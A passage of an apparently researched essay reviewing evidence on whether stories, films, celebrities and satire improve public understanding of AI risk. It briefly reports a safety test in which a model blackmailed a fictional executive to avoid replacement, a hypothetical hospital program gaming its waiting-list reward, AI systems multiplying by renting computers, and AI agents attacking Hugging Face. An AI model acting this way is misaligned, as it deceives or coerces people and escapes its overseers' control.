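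No published study appears to have measured whether the billboards changed anyone's opinion. Press coverage and online comments show that people noticed them, but people who write comments are rarely typical of those who walk past. A furious comment could also come from someone who understood the satire or from someone who thought the billboards were serious.

A randomised experiment could answer much of this at little cost. Participants would see a photograph of the fake advertisement, a plain sign making the same criticism of AI companies, or an advertisement for something else. The experimenter would ask how worried they were and which laws they supported, and then whether they thought the company was real and what the people who put up the sign wanted. Repeating the questions a week later would test for a sleeper effect, though some participants might never have realised that the advertisement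 was a joke, and so would not have discounted it as one.

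## Do films and stories teach people about AI risk, or only frighten them?

A film can hold someone's attention for two hours and make them care about a character, which few jokes do, though people can still dismiss it as "only a movie", much as they dismiss satire as just a joke. In experiments, stories change opinions modestly compared with no message. People also tend to understand stories better than essays, but that advantage could become a disadvantage when the story is about a machine.

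### How a story changes someone's mind

A film might follow Nadia, whose father needs a heart operation. The hospital rewards its scheduling program for shortening the waiting list, and the program has delayed entering his name. The usual explanation of how such a film could change a viewer's mind is transportation, meaning absorption in the story.

A transported viewer stops noticing the cinema and pictures the hospital as a real place. She is frightened when Nadia's father collapses. She doesn't stop to object that somebody would have checked the list, because she is following the plot and wants to enjoy the film. Afterwards she may find it easier to believe that a program could do this, because the film has left her with something like a memory of it happening. *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* attributes changes in belief to this mixture of apparent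 realism, strong feeling and reduced counterarguing, although it also cites studies in which stories had no effect or the opposite effect.

Identification means taking on a character's point of view and goals. A viewer who identifies with Nadia wants what Nadia wants, and so bristles when a manager boasts that the list has never been shorter. A viewer can also be absorbed in the film without identifying with anyone, as people often are with disaster films. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, both absorption and identification make people less able and less willing to argue against a story's message.

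*Empowering Stories* tried to change how absorbed readers were in a story by giving them either a favourable or an unfavourable review of it, then measured how far the story strengthened their belief that they control their own lives. The favourable review seemed to increase the story's effect by about 0.2 standard deviations through transportation (absorption in the story), and by a similar amount through identification in a separate analysis. Both estimates were only just distinguishable from zero. The favourable review could have increased transportation and identification together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

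None of this depends on the story being accurate. A viewer absorbed in Nadia's search might equally accept a final scene in which the program confesses that it despises the sick.

### How far stories shift opinion

Two meta-analyses estimate how much stories persuade people. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) covered stories in several media, while *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covered only film, television and audio drama. The table gives their results for stories compared with no message or an unrelated one.

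| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard: r | Approximate d | Rahmani and colleagues: difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | .17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | .19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | .17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | .23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Across all outcomes, Rahmani and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.24, about the same as humour's average effect on attitudes.

Both teams counted any belief that matched the story as a success, even if the story was wrong. Ruth's mistaken new beliefs from the thriller would therefore have counted as persuasion.

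The effects were smaller outside the laboratory, where viewers can look at their phones or leave the room. Rahmani and colleagues found an average of 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, which could have been chance. The effects did persist to some extent. Studies that measured them between one week and two years later found an average of 0.20, compared with 0.27 for immediate measurements. Those were mostly different studies, though, and in almost all of the ones that questioned people both early and late, the effect declined.

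It is much less certain that a film works better than a plain, serious message, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information. The stories had an average advantage of 0.23, but the margin of error ran from −0.13 to 0.60. For beliefs, the difference was almost exactly zero. Another meta-analysis found that a single story changed attitudes and intentions more than a non-narrative message did, but found no difference in beliefs. A campaigner who wants people to accept a factual claim about AI therefore has little reason to expect a story to do better than an explanation, provided people will sit through the explanation.

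Stories may also do less than campaigners hope to make an issue seem important. Only four experiments in the main analysis measured this, and their average effect could have been due to chance.

### Do people understand a story better?

Persuasion experiments provide little evidence about comprehension, but reading researchers have tested it directly. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 results from experiments that compared stories with expository texts, such as essays and textbooks. Readers understood stories better (g = 0.48), so an average person who read a story would outscore about 68% of people who read an expository text. The advantage for memory was larger (g = 0.72).

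About three-quarters of the 33,078 participants came from one study of a reading test, so the total makes this evidence look stronger than it is. However, removing any single study changed the average little. Mar and colleagues also found that small, imprecise studies of memory, but not of comprehension, tended to report larger advantages for stories. This can happen when studies that find no advantage go unpublished.

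Most of the experiments did not match the content of the two texts, which is a more serious problem for anyone explaining AI. If one group reads about a quarrel between friends and the other reads about volcanoes, the first group may do better because they already know about quarrels. Eight studies tried to control for content. Their average advantage for stories was 0.57, as large as in the other studies, but the margin of error ran from −0.13 to 1.27, which includes zero. These studies don't show whether turning an explanation of the wrong-goal problem into a story would help people understand it.

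Mar and colleagues think stories are easier to understand than essays partly because readers know so much about people. If a character's friends don't invite her to their party, readers can infer that she will feel hurt without being told. They have much less knowledge to draw on when they read an essay about an unfamiliar subject.

### When the character is a machine

The same habit can mislead people about AI. Viewers who attribute human motives to the hospital program, as some listeners might with the phone joke, will follow the plot easily but misunderstand how the program works. An essay might bore them, but it can state outright that the program has no feelings about patients.

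Trippenbach and colleagues have a similar worry about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and other films in which people lose control of machines. They acknowledge that these films help audiences imagine a catastrophe, but argue that charismatic heroes and killer robots distort ideas of what AI can do and make the danger seem like something from a superhero film. They also cite research suggesting that *Black Mirror*, a television series about sinister technology, influences public discussion of technology. But people can use an episode, like a technical term, to talk about a danger they don't understand.

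Films made only to entertain can still change people's views. Rahmani and colleagues included experiments on dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games* and on fiction about conspiracies. On average, programmes made mainly to entertain changed people's views by 0.24 standard deviations, and those made to educate or persuade changed them by 0.23, though the two groups covered different subjects, so this was not a direct comparison. A film about killer robots could plausibly increase support for banning autonomous weapons but also give viewers a false idea of how the weapons choose targets. An experiment that measured only support for the ban would miss this misunderstanding.

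Nadia's film could avoid the trap by treating the program's behaviour as a mystery. Nadia would ask how the waiting list became so short, discover what the hospital rewards, and perhaps try an obvious fix that fails. Viewers would use what they know about people to understand her, and learn about the reward when she did. They would need to understand the mechanism to follow the ending, as they do to get the joke about the unplugged phones.

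### One victim or thousands

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an early experiment with stories about AI, led by Tabi Ward for her honours thesis. In June 2023 the researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories, then edited them. The stories covered facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

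Concern rose whichever story people read, and it rose very slightly more when the story had an individual victim (a coefficient of 0.06, presumably in points on the rating scale). There was no comparison group that read no story, so some of the general rise may have come from answering the same questions twice.

The researchers recommend vivid stories because a mediation analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference between the versions. But they varied the type of victim, not the vividness, which they only measured. People who found a story worrying may have been readier to call it vivid. According to one chart's caption, the stories about individuals seemed less vivid, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.

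They also give practical advice that the experiment did not test. They suggest that readers will struggle to see the danger in asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and prefer a passage about AI systems multiplying into the billions by earning money and renting computers. That passage has no individual victim. A reader who saw only that passage might learn how AI systems could multiply, but not why a harmless-sounding request could go wrong.

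Stories about individuals may also suit some purposes better than others. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis written with health campaigns in mind, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. If the same is true of AI, a story about one fraud victim might get someone to check a suspicious call that seems to come from her bank, but statistics would do more to correct her idea of how common such fraud is.

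### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. It is the most closely studied attempt to warn a whole country with a drama. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, hoped the film would win people over, while conservatives feared it would cause panic.

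In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random telephone surveys across the country on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, before and after it aired. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or weapons. The researchers also examined communications to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The only surprise was a change in President Reagan's favour.

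Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger changes because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they rated their chances of surviving one lower, were less keen to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

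These results are easier to reconcile given that many Americans already agreed with the campaigners. Overpeck notes that polls in 1982 found as many as eight in ten in favour of a freeze. About as many now want safety standards for AI companies. A film could hardly add much to such support, but it could still make people gloomier or more inclined to act.

The question about survival comes closest to testing knowledge. A defence official had claimed that Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and dirt, so some of the people who lowered their estimates of survival had probably learned something. Being less keen to survive sounds more like despair than learning.

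People chose whether to watch the film, and those already afraid of nuclear war may have been keener to see it or more anxious to avoid it. Questioning the same people twice helps, because it shows where each person started. But many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity affected them, which is plausible after weeks of argument in the press, but other news could also have affected them.

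Steyaert (1985) hypothesised that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing them how to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents did feel less able to make a difference, but they intended to do more, though they may not have acted on those intentions. Overpeck describes a few interviews with high school students six months later. One student said the film had something to do with the nuclear issue being a major factor in a first vote, while another called it a flop that his friends had soon tired of discussing.

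*The Day After* may have mattered most through its effect on Ronald Reagan. Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, led to "a stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck is more sceptical. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film had left him "greatly depressed", but he still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe and called for faster work on missile defence. Both accounts could be right if the film contributed to a change that came later, but surveys and memoirs are not enough to separate its effect from that of everything else that frightened Reagan that year.

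### Does a film need a remembered war?

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that *The Day After* changed opinion and policy, but doubt that a film about AI could do the same. In 1983 people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but there has been no AI takeover for people to remember.

One difficulty with this argument is that the film's success is in doubt, at least in influencing opinions on policy. Another is that memories of the war should have made the film more powerful for older viewers than for teenagers, who were born long after it. News reports described some very distressed teenagers and children, though Overpeck thinks the press exaggerated the distress and few people rang the helplines. A survey of reactions by age would test the argument better than anecdotes from either side.

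Ward's experiment offers a small piece of evidence about AI. The researchers report that their most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future, so people evidently did not need to remember such an event to find the story compelling. But they did know what a nerve agent was, so perhaps a story about a new cause of harm still has to involve a kind of harm people recognise.

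AI films would then be harder to understand than to remember. Americans surveyed in 1954 could already describe what a nuclear war would be like, and the makers of *The Day After* did not have to explain why a missile was dangerous. The makers of a film about an AI system pursuing the wrong goal have to explain how the danger arises before it can seem real to the audience. Recent news about rogue AI agents may have made this easier, but someone can remember the headlines and still think the agents were malicious.

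*The Day After* also had the support of an existing movement. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York the year before, and nuclear freeze groups organised viewing parties, vigils and public meetings around the broadcast. Overpeck concludes that the existing debate shaped the film and the response to it more than the film changed the debate. If he is right, a film about AI might be held back less by the lack of a disaster like Hiroshima than by the lack of a movement for worried viewers to join.

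### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached American cinemas in March 2026. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes how Roher, an expectant father, interviews more than 40 experts about AI and asks many of them whether this is a good time to have a child. The film uses animations to explain difficult ideas and includes many dark jokes. Roher ends up as an "apocaloptimist", somebody who takes the dangers seriously but thinks people can still influence what happens.

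Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says the film is meant for people who occasionally use ChatGPT or Gemini but don't know why these tools are controversial. Research gives the film's approach some support. Messages about children did well in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, and Roher's conclusion gives viewers a reason to think they can do something, which *The Day After* apparently did not. But asking experts whether to have a child invites them to judge the future as a whole. Whether an expert answers with an emphatic yes or with silence, the audience doesn't learn how any particular harm would come about.

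Silverstein's own account is an example of how important details can get lost. He writes that an AI worked out how to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced". This probably refers to a safety test in which researchers gave a model access to an invented company's emails. Anyone who knew only Silverstein's sentence would probably think that the executive was real and that the AI was afraid. The wording may be his and not the film's, but people repeat this sort of thing after seeing a documentary.

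Published criticism of the film is mostly about balance. Engadget's reviewer found more anxiety than technological rigour, and wanted to hear more from critics such as Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who appears only briefly. Staff at New York University had similar complaints in *The AI Doc*, a post by Rina, Elvin and colleagues. Casey, one of the contributors, thought the people running AI companies needed tougher questioning. Another, who drafted his review with generative AI, said the number of chief executives made parts of the film feel like a sales pitch.

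Reviewers and university staff are a poor guide to what the intended audience learned. Rina wrote that the film had confirmed how much she already knew. Surveying people as they left the cinema would not help much either, because they had chosen to buy a ticket. A researcher could instead offer free tickets to a random half of a group of occasional chatbot users, then ask everyone the four questions about the wrong-goal problem, including those who never used their ticket. Any difference between the halves would come from the offer rather than from an existing interest in AI documentaries.

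According to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices*, panellists at the college objected after a screening in May that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that help AI companies attract investment, contracts and customers. They offered no measurements, but the reaction to *The Day After* shows how a warning can help the people in charge. Immediately after the broadcast, the Secretary of State said on television that preventing nuclear war was already American policy, and Reagan said much the same two days later. A chief executive who agrees on camera that AI could be catastrophic can likewise present his own company as the safeguard. He may find it harder than Reagan did, since most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

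## What does a famous name add?

Celebrities often give a campaign only a signature, a short post or a face on a poster, which is less than the speakers in *The AI Doc* contributed. The best field experiment shows that a famous name can make people much more likely to pass a message on. The evidence that it changes their beliefs is weaker, and researchers have rarely tested what people learn from it.

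### Attention, liking and expertise

Suppose a singer whom Ruth admires posts that AI systems can learn to chase a score instead of doing what their makers want. Ruth may stop scrolling because she recognises the name. She may warm to the warning because she likes the singer. Psychologists explain this with balance theory, which holds that people find it uncomfortable to like someone while disliking what they support. She may also believe the warning because she assumes the singer knows about AI or has asked people who do.

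Only attention is likely to help Ruth understand the risk, and then only if the post explains it. Liking the celebrity or thinking them an expert gives her a reason to accept a conclusion without following the argument. That can be sensible, since nobody can check everything, but a celebrity could then raise Ruth's concern without improving her understanding. The celebrity may also distract her from the message. Advertisers worry that people will remember the star and forget the product, and there is some evidence that this happens.

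The effect of an endorsement also depends on fit, meaning an obvious connection between the person and the subject. A singer fits a warning about voice-cloning software much better than one about reward scores, because the software could clone her own voice. Fit may matter because people look for sources who can help them with the matter at hand, or because they find a message easier to absorb when it matches what they already associate with the speaker.

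Choosing a speaker who fits the subject is awkward for AI, because the people most closely connected to it are often the ones building it. ScienceBlog reports that Americans gave AI scientists an average trustworthiness rating of 2.97, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. They trust the leaders of AI companies very little. A campaigner may therefore have to choose between a well-informed speaker whom people distrust and a popular one who knows less.

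### Forty-six experiments with celebrities

A meta-analysis of 46 experiments published up to April 2016, with 10,357 participants, found that celebrity endorsements had an average effect of d = 0.04 across all outcomes, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each experiment compared a real celebrity's endorsement of a product, cause or candidate with somebody else's endorsement of it or with no endorsement. On average, celebrities had no detectable effect on people's awareness of a product or on what they intended to do. The researchers found no suitable measurements of actual behaviour.

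Celebrities improved attitudes towards the thing they endorsed compared with having no endorser. The table compares them with some of the alternatives. A negative figure means that people felt less favourable with a celebrity than with the alternative.

| A celebrity compared with | Effect on attitudes (d) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| No endorser | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| An unknown model or athlete | −0.32 | −0.73 to 0.08 |
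| A quality seal or award | −0.44 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| A government employee | −0.45 | −1.01 to 0.12 |
| Another brand | −0.58 | −1.16 to 0.01 |

Only the quality seals and awards clearly did better than celebrities. The comparison with experts, which matters most for AI, was inconclusive. A scientific academy's backing might work like a quality seal, but many people may never have heard of the academy, whereas shoppers know roughly what a quality seal means.

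The effects vary widely around the averages. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.90 for a male actor who suited the product and merely appeared with it, and −0.96 for a female model who did not suit it and openly recommended it. Few experiments are likely to have tested those exact combinations, so the figures are rough. The advantage for men may reflect audiences' prejudices.

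Silent appearances worked better than open recommendations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that a recommendation reminds people that somebody is trying to persuade them. Signing a statement about AI is purely an open recommendation. An actor who mentions in an interview that her family has agreed on a password, in case somebody clones her voice, would be closer to a silent appearance.

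Most of the experiments used print advertisements and measured attitudes straight away, and few were about causes or politics. The effects were also stronger for unfamiliar products. If the same is true of ideas, a celebrity would have added more to a warning about AI in 2020, when the idea was new to most people, than in 2026.

Newer evidence covers social media influencers, who became famous by posting online. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments that compared influencers with other ways of endorsing a brand, and found significant effects on consumer engagement and purchasing. This is more encouraging than the older result, but influencers often address people who chose to follow them, and buying a product is very different from judging a disputed claim about technology.

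Endorsers can also pass on their own image. In *How long does celebrity meaning transfer last?*, Knoll, Matthes and colleagues tested the same people more than once and found that a celebrity's image carried over to the brand, more strongly after about a week. Recruiting a politically divisive star to talk about AI might therefore make the subject itself seem more partisan some days later.

### Vaccination tweets in Indonesia

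In most of these experiments, people looked at an advertisement because a researcher had asked them to. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, studied celebrities' real followers. In 2015 and 2016 they recruited 37 well-known Indonesians, including musicians, actors, television personalities and officials, and nine organisations, all of whom let the researchers tweet about vaccination from their accounts. The researchers drew the tweets at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved.

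A celebrity's message might spread only because so many people see it. The researchers used the way Twitter displayed retweets to separate the effect of the name from the effect of audience size. For example, Dewi might follow a singer and retweet a message the singer has shared to Agus, who doesn't follow the singer. Twitter showed Agus two names, the original poster's and Dewi's. If the singer posted the message first, Agus saw her name. If an unknown student posted it and the singer retweeted it, Agus saw the student's name instead and could not tell that the singer was involved.

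People in Agus's position liked or retweeted the messages 72% more when they could see the celebrity's name. One possible flaw is that Dewi might pass on the singer's own messages more often, or to different friends. The researchers therefore looked separately at retweets they had controlled themselves, and found similar results.

Followers were three times as likely to like or retweet a message in a celebrity's own name as one the celebrity had passed on from a student, even though both showed the celebrity's name. Alatas and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the celebrity effect to celebrities speaking in their own voice. But the celebrities had not written any of the messages, and the software did not let them edit the text. A campaign about AI could get the same benefit by giving a celebrity a script, but followers who found out might feel deceived.

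People may simply prefer a name they recognise, whether or not it belongs to a celebrity. An earlier draft, *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), reported that messages from the nine organisations had a similar advantage over messages from students. The experiment also didn't compare celebrities with doctors, so it can't show whether a singer did better than a paediatrician would have done.

The researchers also added a source, such as a link or a health organisation's account, to some messages at random. People were 27% less likely to retweet the messages with a source. The researchers suggest that citing a source makes information seem less new. If the same applies to claims about AI, accurate claims could spread less when they cite their evidence. But retweets don't measure belief, and people may believe a claim more when it has a source even if they don't share it.

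The researchers interviewed 2,441 Twitter users by telephone to find out what they had learned. About half of the celebrities had been assigned to tweet before the interviews and the rest afterwards, so chance largely decided how many of the tweets each user had already received. Receiving about 15 more tweets in a month made people 21% more likely to know the campaign's hashtag and 4% more likely to know that Indonesia produced its own vaccines, which matters to Muslims who want to be sure that a vaccine is halal. Overall, 58% knew that Indonesia produced its own vaccines, so if the 4% is a relative increase, it amounts to two or three more people in a hundred.

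The tweets did not detectably improve knowledge of the other three facts. Because the researchers tested four facts, the single gain could be due to chance. The estimate for domestic production was 12% in the 2019 draft, so it depends heavily on the analysis. The study found no detectable effect on people's own vaccination decisions, but it was too small to rule one out.

These facts were also much easier to convey than the wrong-goal problem. "Vaccines are free" fits in a tweet and needs no explanation. The Ministry of Health could vouch for it, whereas no comparable authority can settle how likely an AI catastrophe is.

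### Angelina Jolie's operation

Celebrities who disclose an illness have a stronger connection to their subject than most endorsers do. In May 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed because she carried a BRCA1 gene mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

Using insurance records, researchers at Harvard Medical School found that testing for BRCA mutations among American women rose by about 64% in the 15 working days after the article, compared with the 15 before. A jump that large and sudden is unlikely to be a coincidence.

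The women who came forward do not seem to have been those at greatest risk. The share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from about 10% to 7%. That share should have held steady or risen if Jolie had mainly reached carriers who did not know their status. Some women may have chosen regular screening instead of surgery, but it is more likely that many of the new patients had little reason to expect a mutation.

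A separate survey of about 2,500 American adults came close to testing comprehension. Roughly three-quarters knew Jolie's story, but fewer than one in ten had the information needed to compare her risk with that of a woman without the mutation. People who knew the story understood the risk no better than those who didn't. Jolie had stated her doctors' estimates in the article, but most people had probably heard the story second-hand and remembered the operation rather than the numbers.

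A famous victim of AI fraud could have a similar effect. Her story might persuade thousands of people to agree on a family password, including many cautious people who were unlikely to fall for the scam. They would lose little by doing so, but it would matter more if the story also left them with a wildly wrong idea of how common such fraud is.

### An influencer who calls science a lie

People with large followings can also attack experts. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, 2025) tested whether such an attack reduces trust in scientists. Till randomly assigned 470 adults from German-speaking countries to five groups. Four groups watched a four-minute clip in which a YouTube influencer claimed that medical research rests on lies. Three of those groups also saw comments below the video. Half the comments supported the influencer, and the other half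 corrected him, insulted him or did some of each, depending on the group. The control group watched a different young man explain how to shine shoes.

The video did not reduce trust in scientists. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.57 in the control group and between 3.78 and 3.85 in the other groups, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Till combined the four groups that had seen the attack, they trusted scientists slightly more than the control group did but were less interested in research. He had not planned that comparison as his main test and treats it as a result for others to check.

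Viewers didn't believe the influencer. They rated his trustworthiness at about 1.5 out of 5, while the man with the shoes scored almost 4. The participants were very interested in science, more than half had finished college or university, and only three already knew the influencer. Till therefore measured what happens when a stranger insults something the audience values. A comedian or podcaster who told loyal fans that AI researchers invent dangers to raise money might do much more harm, but this trial can't show whether they would.

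The result also suggests that popular messengers who *support* AI researchers have limited influence. If an audience has firm views and no attachment to the speaker, one short video may do little to shift those views in either direction.

### Two statements about AI

Campaigners have used both experts and celebrities in public statements about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most signatories were researchers and other specialists, and the heads of leading AI companies also signed.

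In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. The signatories included Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and five Nobel laureates.

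The famous names got prominent coverage. The organisers' announcement, given in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), puts the AI research pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first among the signatories. The Daily Beast also led with the scientists, but many journalists chose a different order. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put the celebrities first, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put Harry ahead of Hinton, a Nobel laureate. The headline of Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named nobody, but the picture showed Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

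A handful of articles is not a systematic sample, but these suggest a drawback, because a headline that lists who signed has less room to say why. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) fit both into its headline, which added that the technology could surpass human control. Someone who read only the headline would still not have learned how that could happen.

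The organisers may have hoped that such an odd mixture of people would be persuasive. If Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, agree on something, it is less likely to be a partisan ploy. But almost every reader can also find somebody on the list to dislike. Research on single endorsers can't show whether more readers are persuaded by the mixture or put off by a name they dislike.

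The 2025 statement had more than 700 signatures at its launch and almost 65,000 by the time of a later newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. This growth is weak evidence that the statement changed minds, because people who sign a petition have usually agreed with it already or were close to agreeing. Publicity does not guarantee results either. As Semafor recalled, the institute's widely publicised letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt to some AI training, and Silicon Valley did not heed it.

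Polls don't show the effect of the names either. The 2023 YouGov poll, in which 70% of voters backed the same priority, can't show how many would have backed it before the experts' statement. Nolan reports that the Institute ran a poll alongside the 2025 statement and that the public generally agreed with the statement. That poll measured support that already existed, so it can't show whether Prince Harry's name added any.

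To isolate the effect of the famous names, researchers would have to show different people the same statement with different signatories. Comparing the two statements would not isolate it, because one was a call for priority and the other for a ban, they were issued more than two years apart, and Hinton and Bengio signed both.

### Who should deliver the warning?

Researchers have started to vary the messenger, but they often change the message at the same time. The American and Dutch study of extinction warnings is an early example. One reader of its results noticed that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective, and thought his reputation might be the reason. That may be right, but the clip also differs from the others in its script, pictures and length.

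The same problem affects *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: a passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The survey can't show whether Russell's name or his argument made the difference.

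An online experiment on AI's environmental effects varied the messenger separately from the message. Participants read that AI was good or bad for the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The content changed people's views on regulation and subsidies, but the messenger made very little difference. However, scientists and journalists are both plausible sources on the subject, so a bigger contrast between messengers might have had more effect.

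Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that compared more sharply different sources. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received a message about a visible or an invisible AI risk. It came from scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science personalities or an AI system. Participants rated the information's credibility, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and science. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, larger than most effects of celebrities. It did not include entertainers, and none of the measures listed tests comprehension.

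Some people suspect that warnings about AI fail to spread because so many of the speakers are white men who work in technology. If so, women should be less concerned than men. A researcher who surveys American attitudes to AI replied that women were more concerned, since they were more in favour of regulation and of pausing AI development. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because women might be even more concerned if they heard from other speakers.

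In the most recent test, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, ran two rounds of research last summer on what persuades Americans about AI. In the first round, it argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is the hardest of the tests to interpret, because conservatives might have been rejecting either the men or the claim. If they were rejecting the men, a scientist or an actor might have done better.

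Between the rounds, details emerged of how AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Engagious dropped the three executives from its script and told the story of the attack in simple terms instead. The new script had a sizeable persuasive effect. This could mean an event persuades people better than a famous name. But by then participants may have seen the attack in the news, and Engagious did not test the story with the executives' names attached.

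## Does popular material reach people whom technical work does not?

Some people will never open a technical explanation of AI risk, so it hardly matters whether it would have taught them more than a comic clip. If a comic clip about AI doesn't come up on their phones, they will watch a clip about something else. This is the best argument for popular material. It requires only that people learn more about a subject from a funny message on it than from an unrelated one, which the research on satirical news supports.

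In 2026, though, the next clip may well be about AI too. *Memes > Doom* draws on about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI from 2026. The largest group of negative videos complained that AI was ruining art and creative work, while existential risk, data centres and job losses were somewhat less prominent. The sociologist Tina Law is building a similar database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos, according to UC Davis. Her preliminary analysis found explainers, advice on starting a business with AI, videos from companies that develop AI, and some videos made by AI. A clip about the wrong-goal problem could therefore take the place of either a better explanation or an advertisement.

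### The gateway hypothesis

According to the gateway hypothesis, comedy also leads people who would otherwise ignore an issue to start following it elsewhere. *Assumptions About Science in Satirical News and Late-Night Comedy* (Feldman, 2017) draws on earlier research by Baum, who found that entertainment-oriented news programmes increased attention to foreign policy, especially among people with little interest in politics.

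His explanation was that these programmes make paying attention easier and more rewarding. Following a distant war takes effort, and someone who dislikes politics gets little in return. If a chat show discusses the war in simple terms, people already watching can learn the basics with almost no effort and have something to talk about at work. They may then find newspaper reports on the war easier to follow.

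In *The Impact of The Daily Show and The Colbert Report*, Feldman, Leiserowitz and Maibach used a 2008 national survey to show that Americans who watched the two satirical programmes paid more attention to news about science and technology, the environment and global warming. The link was strongest among people with the least formal education, so the researchers called satirical news an "attention equalizer".

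*Watch Colbert & Stewart. Learn Science Stuff* (2012), a blog post about the study, described a link between watching the shows and knowledge. But the survey results concern attention, and someone can follow news about global warming closely without understanding the greenhouse effect.

Self-selection is a bigger problem, as it was in the survey of Colbert's viewers. People who already cared about science had good reason to choose *The Daily Show*, because in 2007 it gave science, technology and the environment a larger share of its coverage than the mainstream news did. The researchers tried to adjust for other differences between viewers and non-viewers, but acknowledged that a single survey could not establish cause.

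The result for education is more encouraging because the hypothesis predicts it, but self-selection could also produce it. Many of the jokes depend on knowing the news, so people with little schooling who enjoyed them may already have been unusually curious. In the randomised experiment with satirical memes, attention rose most among people already interested in politics. This is the opposite of an equalising effect, although the experiment measured attention to the news item itself, not to later coverage.

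An experimenter could test the hypothesis for AI by showing a comic video to a random half of a group and then recording which news articles everyone opened over the next month. This experiment would not show what they had learned. In an interview for Big Think's *The Daily Show*, Feldman said researchers still needed to find out exactly what audiences take away from such programmes.

### Do jokes get people talking?

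Social media platforms tend to show a post to more people when it gets more responses, so a joke that prompts comments may reach more people. In the experiment with the atom pun, participants could type a comment into a box after seeing Dr Devon's post, and 29% wrote something meaningful.

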